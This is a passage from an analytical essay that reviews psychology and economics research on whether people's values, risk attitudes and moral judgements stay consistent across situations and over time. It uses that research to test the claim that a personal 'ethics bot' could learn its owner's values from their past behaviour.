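If-then patterns may explain why people believe that they are consistent. Mischel and Philip Peake observed 63 students at Carleton College and recorded how conscientious they were in places such as the classroom, the library and their dormitory. Other students at the college had chosen which behaviours counted as conscientious. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than those who did not. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, however, they found that the students who considered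 themselves consistent had stable if-then patterns, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the patterns of the others were barely stable. A student may therefore be right to feel that they are always the same person, although someone who saw them only in the library could misjudge how they behave in the dormitory.

A car could use if-then patterns only if it had data on its owner's behaviour in the relevant situations, and a new car has none. Mischel and Shoda offer a possible way around this. They distinguish a situation's outward description, such as "in the library", from its psychological features, such as criticism or a lack of attention. A person who reacts badly to criticism may do so both at the office and at the bowling alley. Similarly, a shopper who buys green products except when short of time might also drive economically except when late. A bot that had learned "if in a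 hurry, then ignore the environment" from the shopper's purchases could apply it to driving on the first day.

This is a more plausible version of the carry-over claim, but the camp study supports only part of it. The researchers chose situations that recurred in many camp activities and showed that children's reactions to them were stable. They did not test whether a child's reactions at camp would predict the child's behaviour at home. The bot would also have to recognise how its owner sees a situation, because two drivers may both be ten minutes late but only one may feel hurried.

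### Traits as distributions

William Fleeson argues in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that both sides of the debate were right about different things. Traits don't predict well what someone will do at a given moment, because the typical person's behaviour varies a great deal, but they predict behaviour over long stretches of time very well.

Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour. In these studies, participants carry a phone or similar device for a week or more and rate their current behaviour several times a day, for example how talkative or hard-working they are being on a scale from 1 to 7. The distributions of an outgoing person's and a shy person's ratings overlap, because both people are sometimes quiet and sometimes talkative, but the outgoing person's is centred higher and stays there from week to week.

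*How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) reports that differences between people accounted for 31% to 55% of the variation in behaviour, depending on the trait, and the rest was variation within the same person. Each person's average was much steadier. For experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness, one week's average correlated with the next week's at between 0.93 and 0.96. How much a person varied was also fairly stable, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.82, so some people are reliably more changeable than others.

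If 31% of the variation lies between people, two reports from the same person at random moments correlate at about 0.31, somewhat higher than the correlations at Newcomb's camp. Part of the difference is probably due to method. People rated themselves, and someone who tends to choose high numbers will look consistent for that reason alone. They also faced the same situations in both weeks, while Newcomb deliberately compared different ones.

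A distribution is more useful to a device than a single score because it also shows how uncertain each prediction is. If a driver's patience varies widely, the car has reason to check with the driver before acting. To predict when the driver is likely to be patient, it would also need the if-then patterns.

### Harman and Doris on character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris brought this research into ethics in the late 1990s to challenge Aristotelian virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality. They argue that most people lack what Doris calls global character traits. A person with a global trait displays it repeatedly in similar situations and across very different ones, including those that make it difficult. A temperate person, for instance, shows restraint in food, drink and sex, whether alone or with friends.

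The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the argument in two stages, which amount to the following steps:

1. If most people had virtues or vices that were global traits, well-designed experiments would find most people acting accordingly.
2. Well-designed experiments do not find this.
3. So most people do not have such virtues or vices.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes that many people do.
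5. So Aristotelian virtue ethics is in serious trouble, at least as an account of how people actually are.

Harman and Doris support step 2 mainly with studies of helping. In 1972, Alice Isen and Paula Levin arranged for some people to find a dime in a public telephone, and then had someone drop papers nearby. Of those who found a dime, 88% helped pick up the papers, compared with 4% of the others. In a 1973 study at a theological seminary, John Darley and Daniel Batson had students pass a man who seemed to be in distress. Of the students who were not in a hurry, 63% helped, compared with 10% of those who were. Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had participants hear a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. When participants were alone, 70% tried to help, but only 7% did when they sat with a stranger who ignored the noise. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of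 participants gave what they believed were lethal electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

Harman and Doris think it significant that such small details had so much effect, because a compassionate person would help a stranger whether or not they had just found a dime.

Some of these studies are weaker than they look. Researchers had trouble replicating the dime study, although other work also links good moods to helping. Laboratory emergencies may be misleading too. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 security-camera recordings of aggression in public places in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and at least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, though, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing in these cases either. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Psychology*,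 replies that the case for the power of situations rests on a wide range of findings, not a few famous experiments.

A more serious problem is that most of these studies observed each person only once. *Aristotelian Moral Psychology and the Situationist Challenge* names four studies that the philosophers' case has largely rested on: Hartshorne and May's, Milgram's, the dime study and the seminary study. Only Hartshorne and May followed the same people from one situation to another. The seminary study shows that hurry reduced helping on average, which is a failure of mean-level consistency. It can't show whether the students' ranking from most to least helpful would have changed in another situation.

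The students' order from most to least helpful could even have stayed the same. Perhaps the most helpful 10% would have stopped whether or not they were in a hurry, and the next 53% would have stopped only if they had time to spare. Each student would then have a fixed level of compassion that being in a hurry could outweigh. But because far more students help when they have time than when they are in a hurry, the correlation between helping in the two situations would be only 0.26. Part of the low agreement between Hartshorne and May's tests may have the same cause, since some tests tempted far more children than others. It can't explain Newcomb's 0.14 in the same way, because he recorded how much the boys did something, not only whether they did it.

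This is a better defence of character than of the ethics bot. Even if the students were perfectly ordered in this way, only about one in six of those who would help when they had time would also help in a hurry. If a car had recorded its owner helping when there was time, and therefore stopped for a stranger when the owner was late, it would usually be doing something the owner would not have done.

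Harman and Doris both allow that people may have some lasting traits. Harman wrote in 1999 that there may be no such thing as character, but ten years later he said that social psychology does not prove this. Doris accepts local traits, which are limited to narrow kinds of situation. On this view, someone may be reliably honest in court and reliably dishonest in a bar. Local traits would be enough to support a separate bot in each device, but not the Etzionis' single profile.

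### Consistency as the agent sees it

Many defenders of virtue ethics reply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought, so experiments on ordinary people cannot refute the theory. This reply does not help the Etzionis, who need ordinary car owners to act consistently.

Rachana Kamtekar argues that researchers should judge consistency by the person's own goals and outlook, because behaviour that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to the person. For example, a man who tips waiters generously but never gives to beggars might seem inconsistent. If he regards a tip as payment for work and thinks gifts to beggars do harm, he is applying the same values in both cases. The hurried seminary students may also have had a reason to walk on, since they had agreed to give a talk and people were waiting for them.

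Such explanations don't account for all the findings. The *Moral Psychology* entry points out that some of the hurried students did not even notice the man, so they can't have weighed his needs against their appointment. Nobody would give not having found a dime as a reason for not helping.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver offer a different explanation for some of the failures to help. They think people in these experiments are confused and afraid of embarrassment, and underestimate how strongly this fear affects them. A participant who stays seated while a woman cries out may care about her as much as one who rushes to the door, but dread looking foolish in front of the stranger. Both motives could be present in every situation, and what a person does would depend on which one the situation brings out.

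Christian Miller (2023) argues that philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition should stop sorting people into categories such as virtuous and vicious, because research has shown that character is more complicated. He thinks most people have mixed traits, which are as broad as virtues but contain both good and bad tendencies. For example, a person may want both to relieve others' suffering and to avoid embarrassment, and carry both desires into every situation. Their behaviour would vary with the situation even though their character stayed the same.

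Mischel and Shoda's theory leads to a similar conclusion. They count goals and values among the lasting parts of a personality, along with beliefs, feelings, plans and ways of interpreting events. Different situations activate different parts, so behaviour changes even if the personality remains the same. According to the encyclopedia's entry on character, this does not refute Harman and Doris, since a person's stable patterns could all be narrow. The entry also quotes the psychologist John Johnson's complaint that the theory mostly gives new names to ordinary desires, beliefs and abilities.

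These replies make premise 1 of the Etzionis' argument easier to believe by weakening the link between values and behaviour, but premises 3 and 4 depend on that link. If the same values can lead someone to help on Monday and walk past on Tuesday, a bot can't infer those values from a record of both days unless it also has information about what the person noticed, believed and feared. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* discusses the same difficulty for people judging each other's character. If most people have only local traits, there is little hope of judging their character accurately in general terms. Even if most people have broad but mixed traits, it isn't obvious that such judgments are reliable.

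If we were free to attribute any beliefs about beggars to the tipping man, we could reconcile almost any behaviour with constant values. We can test whether his values are constant only if we find out his beliefs separately, for example by asking him, and then predict what he will do in a case we have not yet seen.

### Moral behaviour in daily life

Unlike most of the experiments in the philosophers' debate, recent studies follow the same people through ordinary days. In *Virtues in action*, Bleidorn and Denissen asked 83 working mothers and fathers to report on their behaviour by smartphone for ten days. They collected 4,342 reports, some from moments when participants were acting as parents and others from when they were at work. The participants' behaviour varied widely in how virtuous it was. We would expect the opposite if each person had a fixed amount of each virtue and displayed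 it at every opportunity.

Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, studied character strengths, which are positively valued characteristics, in 199 German-speaking adults. The participants first described their character in general, then reported daily for two weeks how much they had shown each strength. The general descriptions agreed well with the daily reports, as Fleeson's view predicts. The participants were mostly women, with an average age of 26, so the results may not hold for everyone.

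In both studies, people reported on themselves. Someone who thinks of herself as kind may remember an ordinary day as a kind one, and her daily reports would then match her general description whatever she had done. Hartshorne and May avoided this problem by testing what children did, but they had to set up the temptations themselves. An ethics bot with access to bank records and a car's sensors could observe real conduct without staging situations. But it would mostly observe the situations its owner usually gets into, and would have the least evidence about unfamiliar ones, where a new device most needs guidance.

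## Whether economic choices in one domain predict choices in another

Insurers and employers keep records much like those an ethics bot would use. The records show what people chose with their own money, sometimes in several domains, outside any experiment or survey. Economists also have a model of how a consistent person would choose, so they can check whether two choices are consistent with each other.

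Most of this research concerns attitudes to risk. Risk aversion is easier to compare across domains than a moral value such as kindness, because the stakes are always money. If risk aversion doesn't carry over from car insurance to pensions, there is less reason to assume that concern for the environment carries over from shopping to driving, although values may be steadier than attitudes to risk.

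### Home and car insurance

In the standard model, people choose the option with the highest expected utility: they weigh how good each outcome would be by its probability. A common version gives wealth w the utility

u(w) = −e^(−aw),

where a higher a means a stronger dislike of risk. Choices of deductible, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves, put limits on a.

Suppose a household has a 5% chance of making one claim on its home insurance this year. It pays $30 extra to cut its deductible from $500 to $250, which saves it $12.50 on average, so its risk aversion, a, must be at least 0.0025. A household that risk-averse would refuse a coin toss that could lose it $100 unless it stood to win about $134. The same household turns down an identical cut on its car insurance, where the chance of a claim is also 5% and the price is $14. This implies that a is at most about 0.0003, so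 no single value of a fits both choices. With a that low, the household would accept the coin toss if it stood to win about $103.

In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) applied this kind of test to the deductibles real households chose for three types of home and car insurance. They rejected the hypothesis that a household is equally risk averse in all three. Many households were more risk averse about their homes than about their cars, and the result held when they changed several of the model's assumptions.

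However, the model assumes that households know their true chance of making a claim. If the household in the example believed its chance of a claim on the home was 12%, it would expect to save $30 and might pay that much without disliking risk. Different beliefs about home and car could then explain its choices, even if its attitude to risk was the same for both. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) later assumed that preferences were stable and used this to narrow down which attitudes to risk could explain the choices, in a model that also allowed for departures from expected utility. This is a reasonable way to study risk, but it can't be evidence for stability, since they assumed it.

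### Six choices by the same employees

In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied 12,752 American employees of the aluminium producer Alcoa. In 2004 the employees chose how much health, prescription drug, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance to take from a new set of benefits. They also chose how much of their contributions to a 401(k), a workplace pension account, to put in the safest funds. The options within each domain differed almost only in how much financial risk the employee kept, so the researchers could rank them from riskiest to safest without a model. The table gives the correlations between the ranks of employees' choices in each pair of domains.

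| | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Drugs | | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Dental | | | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Short-term disability | | | | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Long-term disability | | | | | 0.03 |

The average correlation is 0.19. The correlations fell only slightly when Einav and colleagues controlled for each employee's predicted and actual claims. Those controls matter because employees who expect to be ill might buy more of every kind of insurance, which would produce such correlations without any shared attitude to risk.

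The paperwork may explain some of the agreement, because employees made all five insurance choices on the same worksheet but chose their pension funds separately. Someone who ticked the highest level of cover each time would look consistently cautious. The pension result probably isn't due to some employees having chosen their funds years earlier, because new employees' pension choices were no more closely related to their health insurance choices.

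Low correlations don't prove that people are inconsistent either. Suppose dental cover is so cheap that everyone except the boldest employee buys it, and drug cover is so expensive that only the most cautious one does. The correlation would be close to zero even if every employee had a fixed attitude to risk. Einav and colleagues therefore looked for a fairer benchmark than a correlation of 1. Alcoa had redesigned its health plans between 2003 and 2004, and the same employees' health insurance choices in those two years correlated at only 0.20. By that standard, the correlations between different kinds of insurance are high.

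When the menu stayed the same from 2004 to 2005, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.9, which the researchers attributed to inertia. A bot could easily mistake such consistency for a firm preference when its owner had never looked at the form again.

### Ranks and levels

Einav and colleagues also used a model to calculate how many employees made choices consistent with a single level of risk aversion. About 30% did so across all six domains when the model could scale everyone's risk aversion in a given domain by the same factor. Without this scaling, only 5.3% did according to the article's text, or 8% according to its table. These figures include the roughly 5% of employees who always chose the safest option, which is consistent with a single level of risk aversion whatever the prices are. For the five kinds of insurance alone, 31% made consistent choices without scaling, but 26% had always chosen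 the safest option. So there is little evidence that many people weigh risks the same way in every domain.

The two teams ran different tests, which helps to explain why one stresses instability and the other a common component. The 2011 study of deductibles tested whether each household had exactly the same level of risk aversion in every domain. Households would fail that test even if they were all more cautious about their homes by the same amount. Einav and colleagues tested only whether people ranked consistently relative to one another across domains, and compared the result with no consistency at all. They accept that levels of risk aversion may differ between domains and consider the two studies complementary.

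A bot that has only its owner's records needs the levels to match across domains, as Ana's car did. But even a manufacturer with data on thousands of other people would learn little about a person's pension choices from their insurance choices.

The size of the stakes also matters. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts*, compared households' choices in three kinds of property insurance and two kinds of liability insurance. Households tended to keep their rank relative to one another between choices with similar stakes, but not between choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. An ethics bot would often have to predict choices at very different stakes, for example using whether someone pays a few cents extra for recycled paper to predict their yearly budget for charity.

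### Measures of risk that disagree

Insurance is only one way to observe someone's attitude to risk. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. For some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks, and for others, how often they do risky things, such as drinking alcohol. In behavioural tasks, people might choose between lotteries or decide how far to inflate a simulated balloon. The table shows how well measures of the same kind agree and how reliable they are, with reliability estimated from repeated measurements of the same people.

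| Kind of measure | Average correlation within the kind | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Self-reported frequency of risky acts | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The average correlation was 0.17 across all pairs of measures and about 0.1 or less between measures of different kinds. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more.

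Random error could explain much of the disagreement between behavioural tasks. The correction used earlier for the pupils' values would raise the average correlation between tasks from 0.20 to 0.8. But it would raise a correlation of 0.1 between a self-rating and a task only to about 0.26, so the two would probably still give different results about who takes risks even if both were perfectly reliable. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Agreement depended much more on whether the two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same domain.

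Opportunity may be part of the reason. People with cars have more chances to drive dangerously than people without them, whatever they think about risk. Reports of risky acts also vary in reliability, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. The low figure for ethical matters is discouraging for a bot meant to learn moral preferences, though people who can't reliably report such acts may still leave accurate records of them.

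### Generosity across games

Economists often study concern for others with games in which players' decisions affect how much real money they and someone else receive. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand collected decisions from over 1,400 people for *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' That Is Domain General and Temporally Stable* (2014). People who paid to benefit others in one game tended to do so in other games. They also reported cooperating more outside the games and put more effort into a task that helped others. However, they were no more willing than other people to pay to punish those who broke a norm. A bot that treated every sacrifice for a group as a sign of the same value would therefore confuse two tendencies.

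Later studies also found consistency. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) reports that cooperation was stable across settings among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (2023), each participant faced ten situations involving behaviour such as generosity, trust and sharing work, and people tended to behave consistently across them.

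Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, set a harder test. They asked whether a precise theory of fairness could use a person's decisions in some games to predict what the same person would do in others. The theory, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, assumes that people dislike inequality in either direction. With two players, it gives each one the utility

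U = own money − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead of the other player).

Blanco and colleagues measured α, which they call envy, and β, which they call guilt, in 61 students. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split £20 and the other can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. The researchers calculated each student's α from the lowest offer the student would accept. For β, students chose either to keep £20 and leave the other player with nothing, or to have both players receive the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. A student who preferred £12 each to the £20, but not £11 each, would be indifferent at about £11.50 each, so β would be 1 − 11.5/20, or about 0.43.

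The students then had £10 each in a public-good game, where every £1 they contributed paid 70p to both players. For a player who is ahead, contributing £1 costs 30p and narrows the lead by £1, so it is worth doing only if β is more than 0.3. Twenty students had a β below 0.3 and, under the theory, should have contributed nothing. In fact, 17 students contributed nothing, so the theory was close on the total, but it did poorly at predicting which students they would be. Of the 20 who should have contributed nothing, 13 contributed something, while 10 of the other 41 contributed nothing.

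By contrast, in a game where the second player could return or exploit the first player's cooperation, the theory predicted the group's behaviour badly but helped to tell individuals apart. It predicted that 20 students would exploit the cooperation, but 38 did. Of the 20 students with a low β, 16 exploited it, compared with 22 of the other 41. How well a model predicts a group's total therefore doesn't show how well it distinguishes between the group's members.

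Correlations between the students' decisions in different roles ranged from −0.03 to 0.49 and averaged about 0.2, close to the figure for Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty. But some students followed a pattern that the theory doesn't capture. Nine cooperated in all four key decisions and eleven in none. If the decisions had been unrelated, only about eight students in total would have done either.

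These results are compatible with a general tendency to cooperate. With 61 people, a correlation must be about 0.25 for researchers to confidently distinguish it from zero, but with 1,400 people, 0.05 is enough. A large study can therefore establish a tendency too weak to predict what one person will do.

Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives. Some students may offer an equal split because they dislike inequality, and others because they fear rejection. A student may also return a favour without being generous to someone who has done nothing for them. The researchers note that an apparently unstable preference for altruism could be several stable but narrower motives. They would therefore expect good predictions only between games that involve the same motives, and they say it is hard to know in advance which games do.

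### From games to life outside the laboratory

Games resemble each other more than they resemble everyday life, and players know that researchers will see their decisions. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared participants' decisions in several games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. The decisions in the games explained both poorly.

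Franzen and Pointner did find a link in *The External Validity of Giving in the Dictator Game* (2013). Weeks or years after participants played a game in which they could share money, the researchers sent them cash in letters that seemed to have gone to the wrong address. People who had shared in the game returned the letters more often than people who had given nothing. Both kinds of result could be right, since passing on someone else's money is closer to the game than, say, giving up an afternoon to help a neighbour. But the results give a device maker little reason to expect generosity in one setting to reliably predict generosity in another.

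### How much one choice tells an observer

In the Alcoa data, an employee's five other choices account for about 23% of the variance in health insurance choices, so knowing them would reduce the typical error in guessing that employee's cover by roughly 12%. Knowing age, sex, pay and similar facts would reduce it by only 2%, so Einav and colleagues have good reason to call the common component important. For the pension, however, knowing the five insurance choices would reduce the error by only 0.2%, about a tenth of the reduction from the same personal facts.

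One closely related choice can also predict a choice better than several distant ones combined. People's choice of drug insurance alone accounts for about 20% of the variance in their choice of health insurance, while the other four choices together account for 8%.

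## How stable values and moral judgements are over time

Premise 2 of the Etzionis' argument is that a person's values last long enough for past behaviour to guide later decisions. A bot may take months or years to build a profile, so even slow changes in values could make the profile out of date. If people also judge the same case differently a few days apart, a bot's decisions will often differ from theirs, however accurate its profile is. Psychologists have studied slow change by repeating questionnaires about general values after several years, and fast change by asking people to judge the same moral cases again after a few days.

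### Values over years

In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave Schwartz's portrait questionnaire to 270 people three times between the ages of 20 and 28, at four-year intervals. The rank-order correlations, which measure how well people kept their rank in the group, averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. At 0.69, someone who cares more about a value than 84% of the group does should still care more about it than roughly 75% do four years later.

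These correlations are higher than the 0.42 and 0.52 that Daniel and colleagues found between pupils' values in different roles. But the pupils answered a less reliable questionnaire, so the difference doesn't show that values vary less over time than between contexts.

On average, conservation, self-transcendence and power also became more important to these young adults, achievement became less important, and openness to change stayed the same.

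Older adults also mostly keep their rank relative to other people. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and found their priorities highly stable. The exception was conservation among women, which was most stable at about age 50 and became less stable afterwards. Older people gave more weight to self-transcendence and conservation than younger people did. This difference could mean that people's values change as they age, or that the generations have always differed.

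Researchers can separate these explanations better by following the same people for decades. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The other covered 7,833 people from the general population over 26 years, although most took part for only some of that time. Rank-order correlations between one survey and the next ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 among the activists and from 0.32 to 0.72 in the general population, where they mostly rose with age.

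The lowest correlation, 0.32, was for self-transcendence (concern for others) over the nine years between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties. But the survey measured it with only two questions, about helping others and being socially and politically active, so random error probably explains much of the low correlation. By their mid-forties, people's answers four years apart correlated at 0.56.

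Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, contrary to the common view that they settle in early adulthood. The average changes were small, though. Over 18 years, the activists' rating of self-transcendence rose from 6.19 to 6.41 on a nine-point scale, about a fifth of the typical spread between people.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) found similarly slow change among 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. Over 11 years, universalism rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, while stimulation and achievement fell by slightly less. Benevolence didn't change on average, but it tended to rise in younger adults and fall in older ones.

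In all three panels, roughly half of the variation in ratings was between the same person's answers in different years. Steady individual trends accounted for only 1% to 10% of the total variation. The rest of the variation within people was mostly ups and downs, and the panels can't show how much of that was real change.

Studies with shorter intervals suggest that much of this disagreement was error or brief fluctuation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that people's answers correlated at about 0.75 after only six weeks, when few people would have changed their outlook on life. That is no higher than the second of the four-year correlations among the young adults. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and different versions of the questionnaire, but it suggests that slow change adds little to the disagreement already present after six weeks.

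Changes in a person's life may matter more. In studies of people going through transitions such as migration and parenthood, the correlation between measurements taken one to two years apart was only 0.56.

It is harder to say how stable each person's own ranking of values is, and a device with only its owner's records would have to rely on that ranking. Vecchione and colleagues correlated each person's ten scores with the same person's scores four years later. For three quarters of the group, the correlation was above 0.45 in the first period and above 0.61 in the second. But people broadly agree about values. The Dutch panel rated benevolence and universalism highest and achievement and stimulation lowest. Two strangers' scores would therefore usually correlate too, so a correlation of 0.45 may reflect little that is specific to the person.

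### The same dilemma a week later

A person can keep the same general values and still judge a particular case differently from one week to the next. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, tested this with sacrificial dilemmas, where saving one thing of value means sacrificing another. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The researchers asked 122 adults to judge five such actions, then again at least eight days later. The share of sacrifices that people approved of the first time correlated at 0.66 with the share they approved of the second time. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, those who approved of sacrifices more readily than others tended to do so across eight contexts known to affect such judgements.

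However, an overall score can hide reversals. Someone who approves of one sacrifice and rejects another, and a week later does the opposite, has the same score both times. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) therefore examined each judgement separately. In the study, 288 people read six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should go ahead. Six to eight days later, they judged the same cases again, with only the characters' names changed.

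About half of the ratings changed between the two sessions, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one about gas. Reversals were spread widely across people. Although 46% of participants never reversed a judgement, most of the others reversed only one or two of their six. The correlations between sessions averaged 0.66, which matches the figure Helzer and colleagues found and is similar to those for other measures of moral opinion. Judgements about killing may therefore be no less stable than moral judgements in general.

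### Who should get the kidney

Both studies asked whether someone should act or do nothing, but a device more often has to choose between two actions that each have advantages. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of choice by showing people pairs of fictional patients and asking which one should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them.

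The researchers ran two studies, each with ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed the answers of 19 people in the first and 52 in the second. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. They changed the order of the features and which patient was on the left to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. In controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 10% to 15% of the time according to the article's discussion, or 10% to 18% according to its abstract. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent in all six repeated cases.

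Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In the second study, people saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, in one case averaging 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer.

Boerstler and colleagues found a better explanation in how close the decision was. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score by multiplying each feature by the weight that the person puts on it and adding up the results. The chance of choosing patient A over patient B then depends on the difference between their scores:

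ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B.

If two patients' scores are equal, the person chooses each patient half the time. If the scores differ by about 1.7, the person chooses the higher-scoring patient 85% of the time, and if they differ by 4.6, 99% of the time. In the controversial cases, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (r = 0.43).

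The weights in this model stay constant but the answers vary, so people who change their answers may have stable values and be facing a close decision. That would support premise 2, but it also makes the weights harder for a bot to learn. A bot can learn little from easy cases about how someone weighs years of life against time on the waiting list, because almost any sensible weights give the same answer. It can learn the most from close cases, where people are least consistent.

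The researchers also tested whether the weights changed between sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% to 75% for models of two different people. A person's judgements in one session therefore seem only slightly more similar to their own in another session than to someone else's.

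This comparison exaggerates people's inconsistency, though. When the researchers simulated a participant who always followed the same rules, the models from different sessions still agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to estimate the rules precisely. The models used to compare different people contained less of this error because they drew on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers. With equal amounts of data, the gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others would probably be wider than six points.

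### A larger test

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with many more people, in five sessions about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of them completed all five. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, now described by eight features, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

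The researchers varied the difficulty of the six repeated pairs. In two pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two others, two features favoured each patient and the remaining four were equal. In the hardest two, four features favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. Response stability concerns the repeated pairs:

response stability = number of times the person gave their more common answer ÷ number of times they saw the pair.

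Someone who saw a pair of patients six times and chose the same one five times has a response stability of 0.83. Across the six pairs, people departed from their more common answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and least often for the two pairs with the fewest trade-offs. People whose decisions drew on more features were less consistent.

This measure makes people look more consistent than they are, because the researchers identify the usual answer only after seeing all the answers. In six coin tosses, the more common side comes up about 66% of the time on average, so a person with no preference can score 0.66.

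Model stability concerns the person's whole way of deciding. The researchers fitted a model to each session's 60 answers, had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random pairs, and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that some people's weights shifted within days.

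Participants whose answers were stable usually had stable models too. When the researchers split the participants at the median of each measure, 147 were in the more stable half on both and 153 were in the less stable half on both. The more stable group relied on relatively few features and put increasing weight on the most important one as the sessions went on. The less stable group used many features and changed the weights considerably from session to session. Another 55 people changed their answers a lot although their models remained fairly stable. They also used many features, but took longer over each decision than the less stable group.

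Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of AI model to predict people's choices. Two kinds learned from one person's answers at a time, and their error rates were about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The third was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on everyone's answers together. Its error rate differed by only 5 points between these groups but was higher than the other models' for every group. A current language model might do much better, so this result is weak evidence on whether a bot should learn from one owner or from many.

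For people who were unstable on both measures, predictions also worsened over time. This was clear for models trained on three of the first four sessions. If a bot's accuracy can decline over a few days, its designers need to know how often to update it for each owner, not just on average.

### How accurate a perfect model could be

People's inconsistency limits how accurately anything can predict their answers. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a case 85% of the time and departs from it at random. Even with unlimited data about that person, the best possible prediction is always the usual answer, which will be right 85% of the time.

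The person's own earlier answer is a worse guide. If p is how often they give their usual answer, two of their answers agree when both are usual or both are unusual, so

agreement between two answers = p² + (1 − p)².

With p = 0.85, this is 0.7225 + 0.0225, or about 75%. A model that always predicts a person's usual answer will therefore match their next answer more often than one of their own past answers would. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of an imperfect model, which is right about the person's usual answer 90% of the time.

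| How often the person gives their usual answer (the best possible accuracy) | How often two of their answers agree | Accuracy of a model that knows 90% of their usual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% |
| 85% | 75% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 94% | 89% | 85% |
| 99% | 98% | 89% |

A model that scores 78% may thus look mediocre even though it has learned nearly everything it could about someone who is only 85% consistent. The difference between the first two columns also matters when researchers test a digital twin, a language model that answers as a particular person would, and divide its accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. A perfect twin of this person would score 85 ÷ 75, or about 113%.

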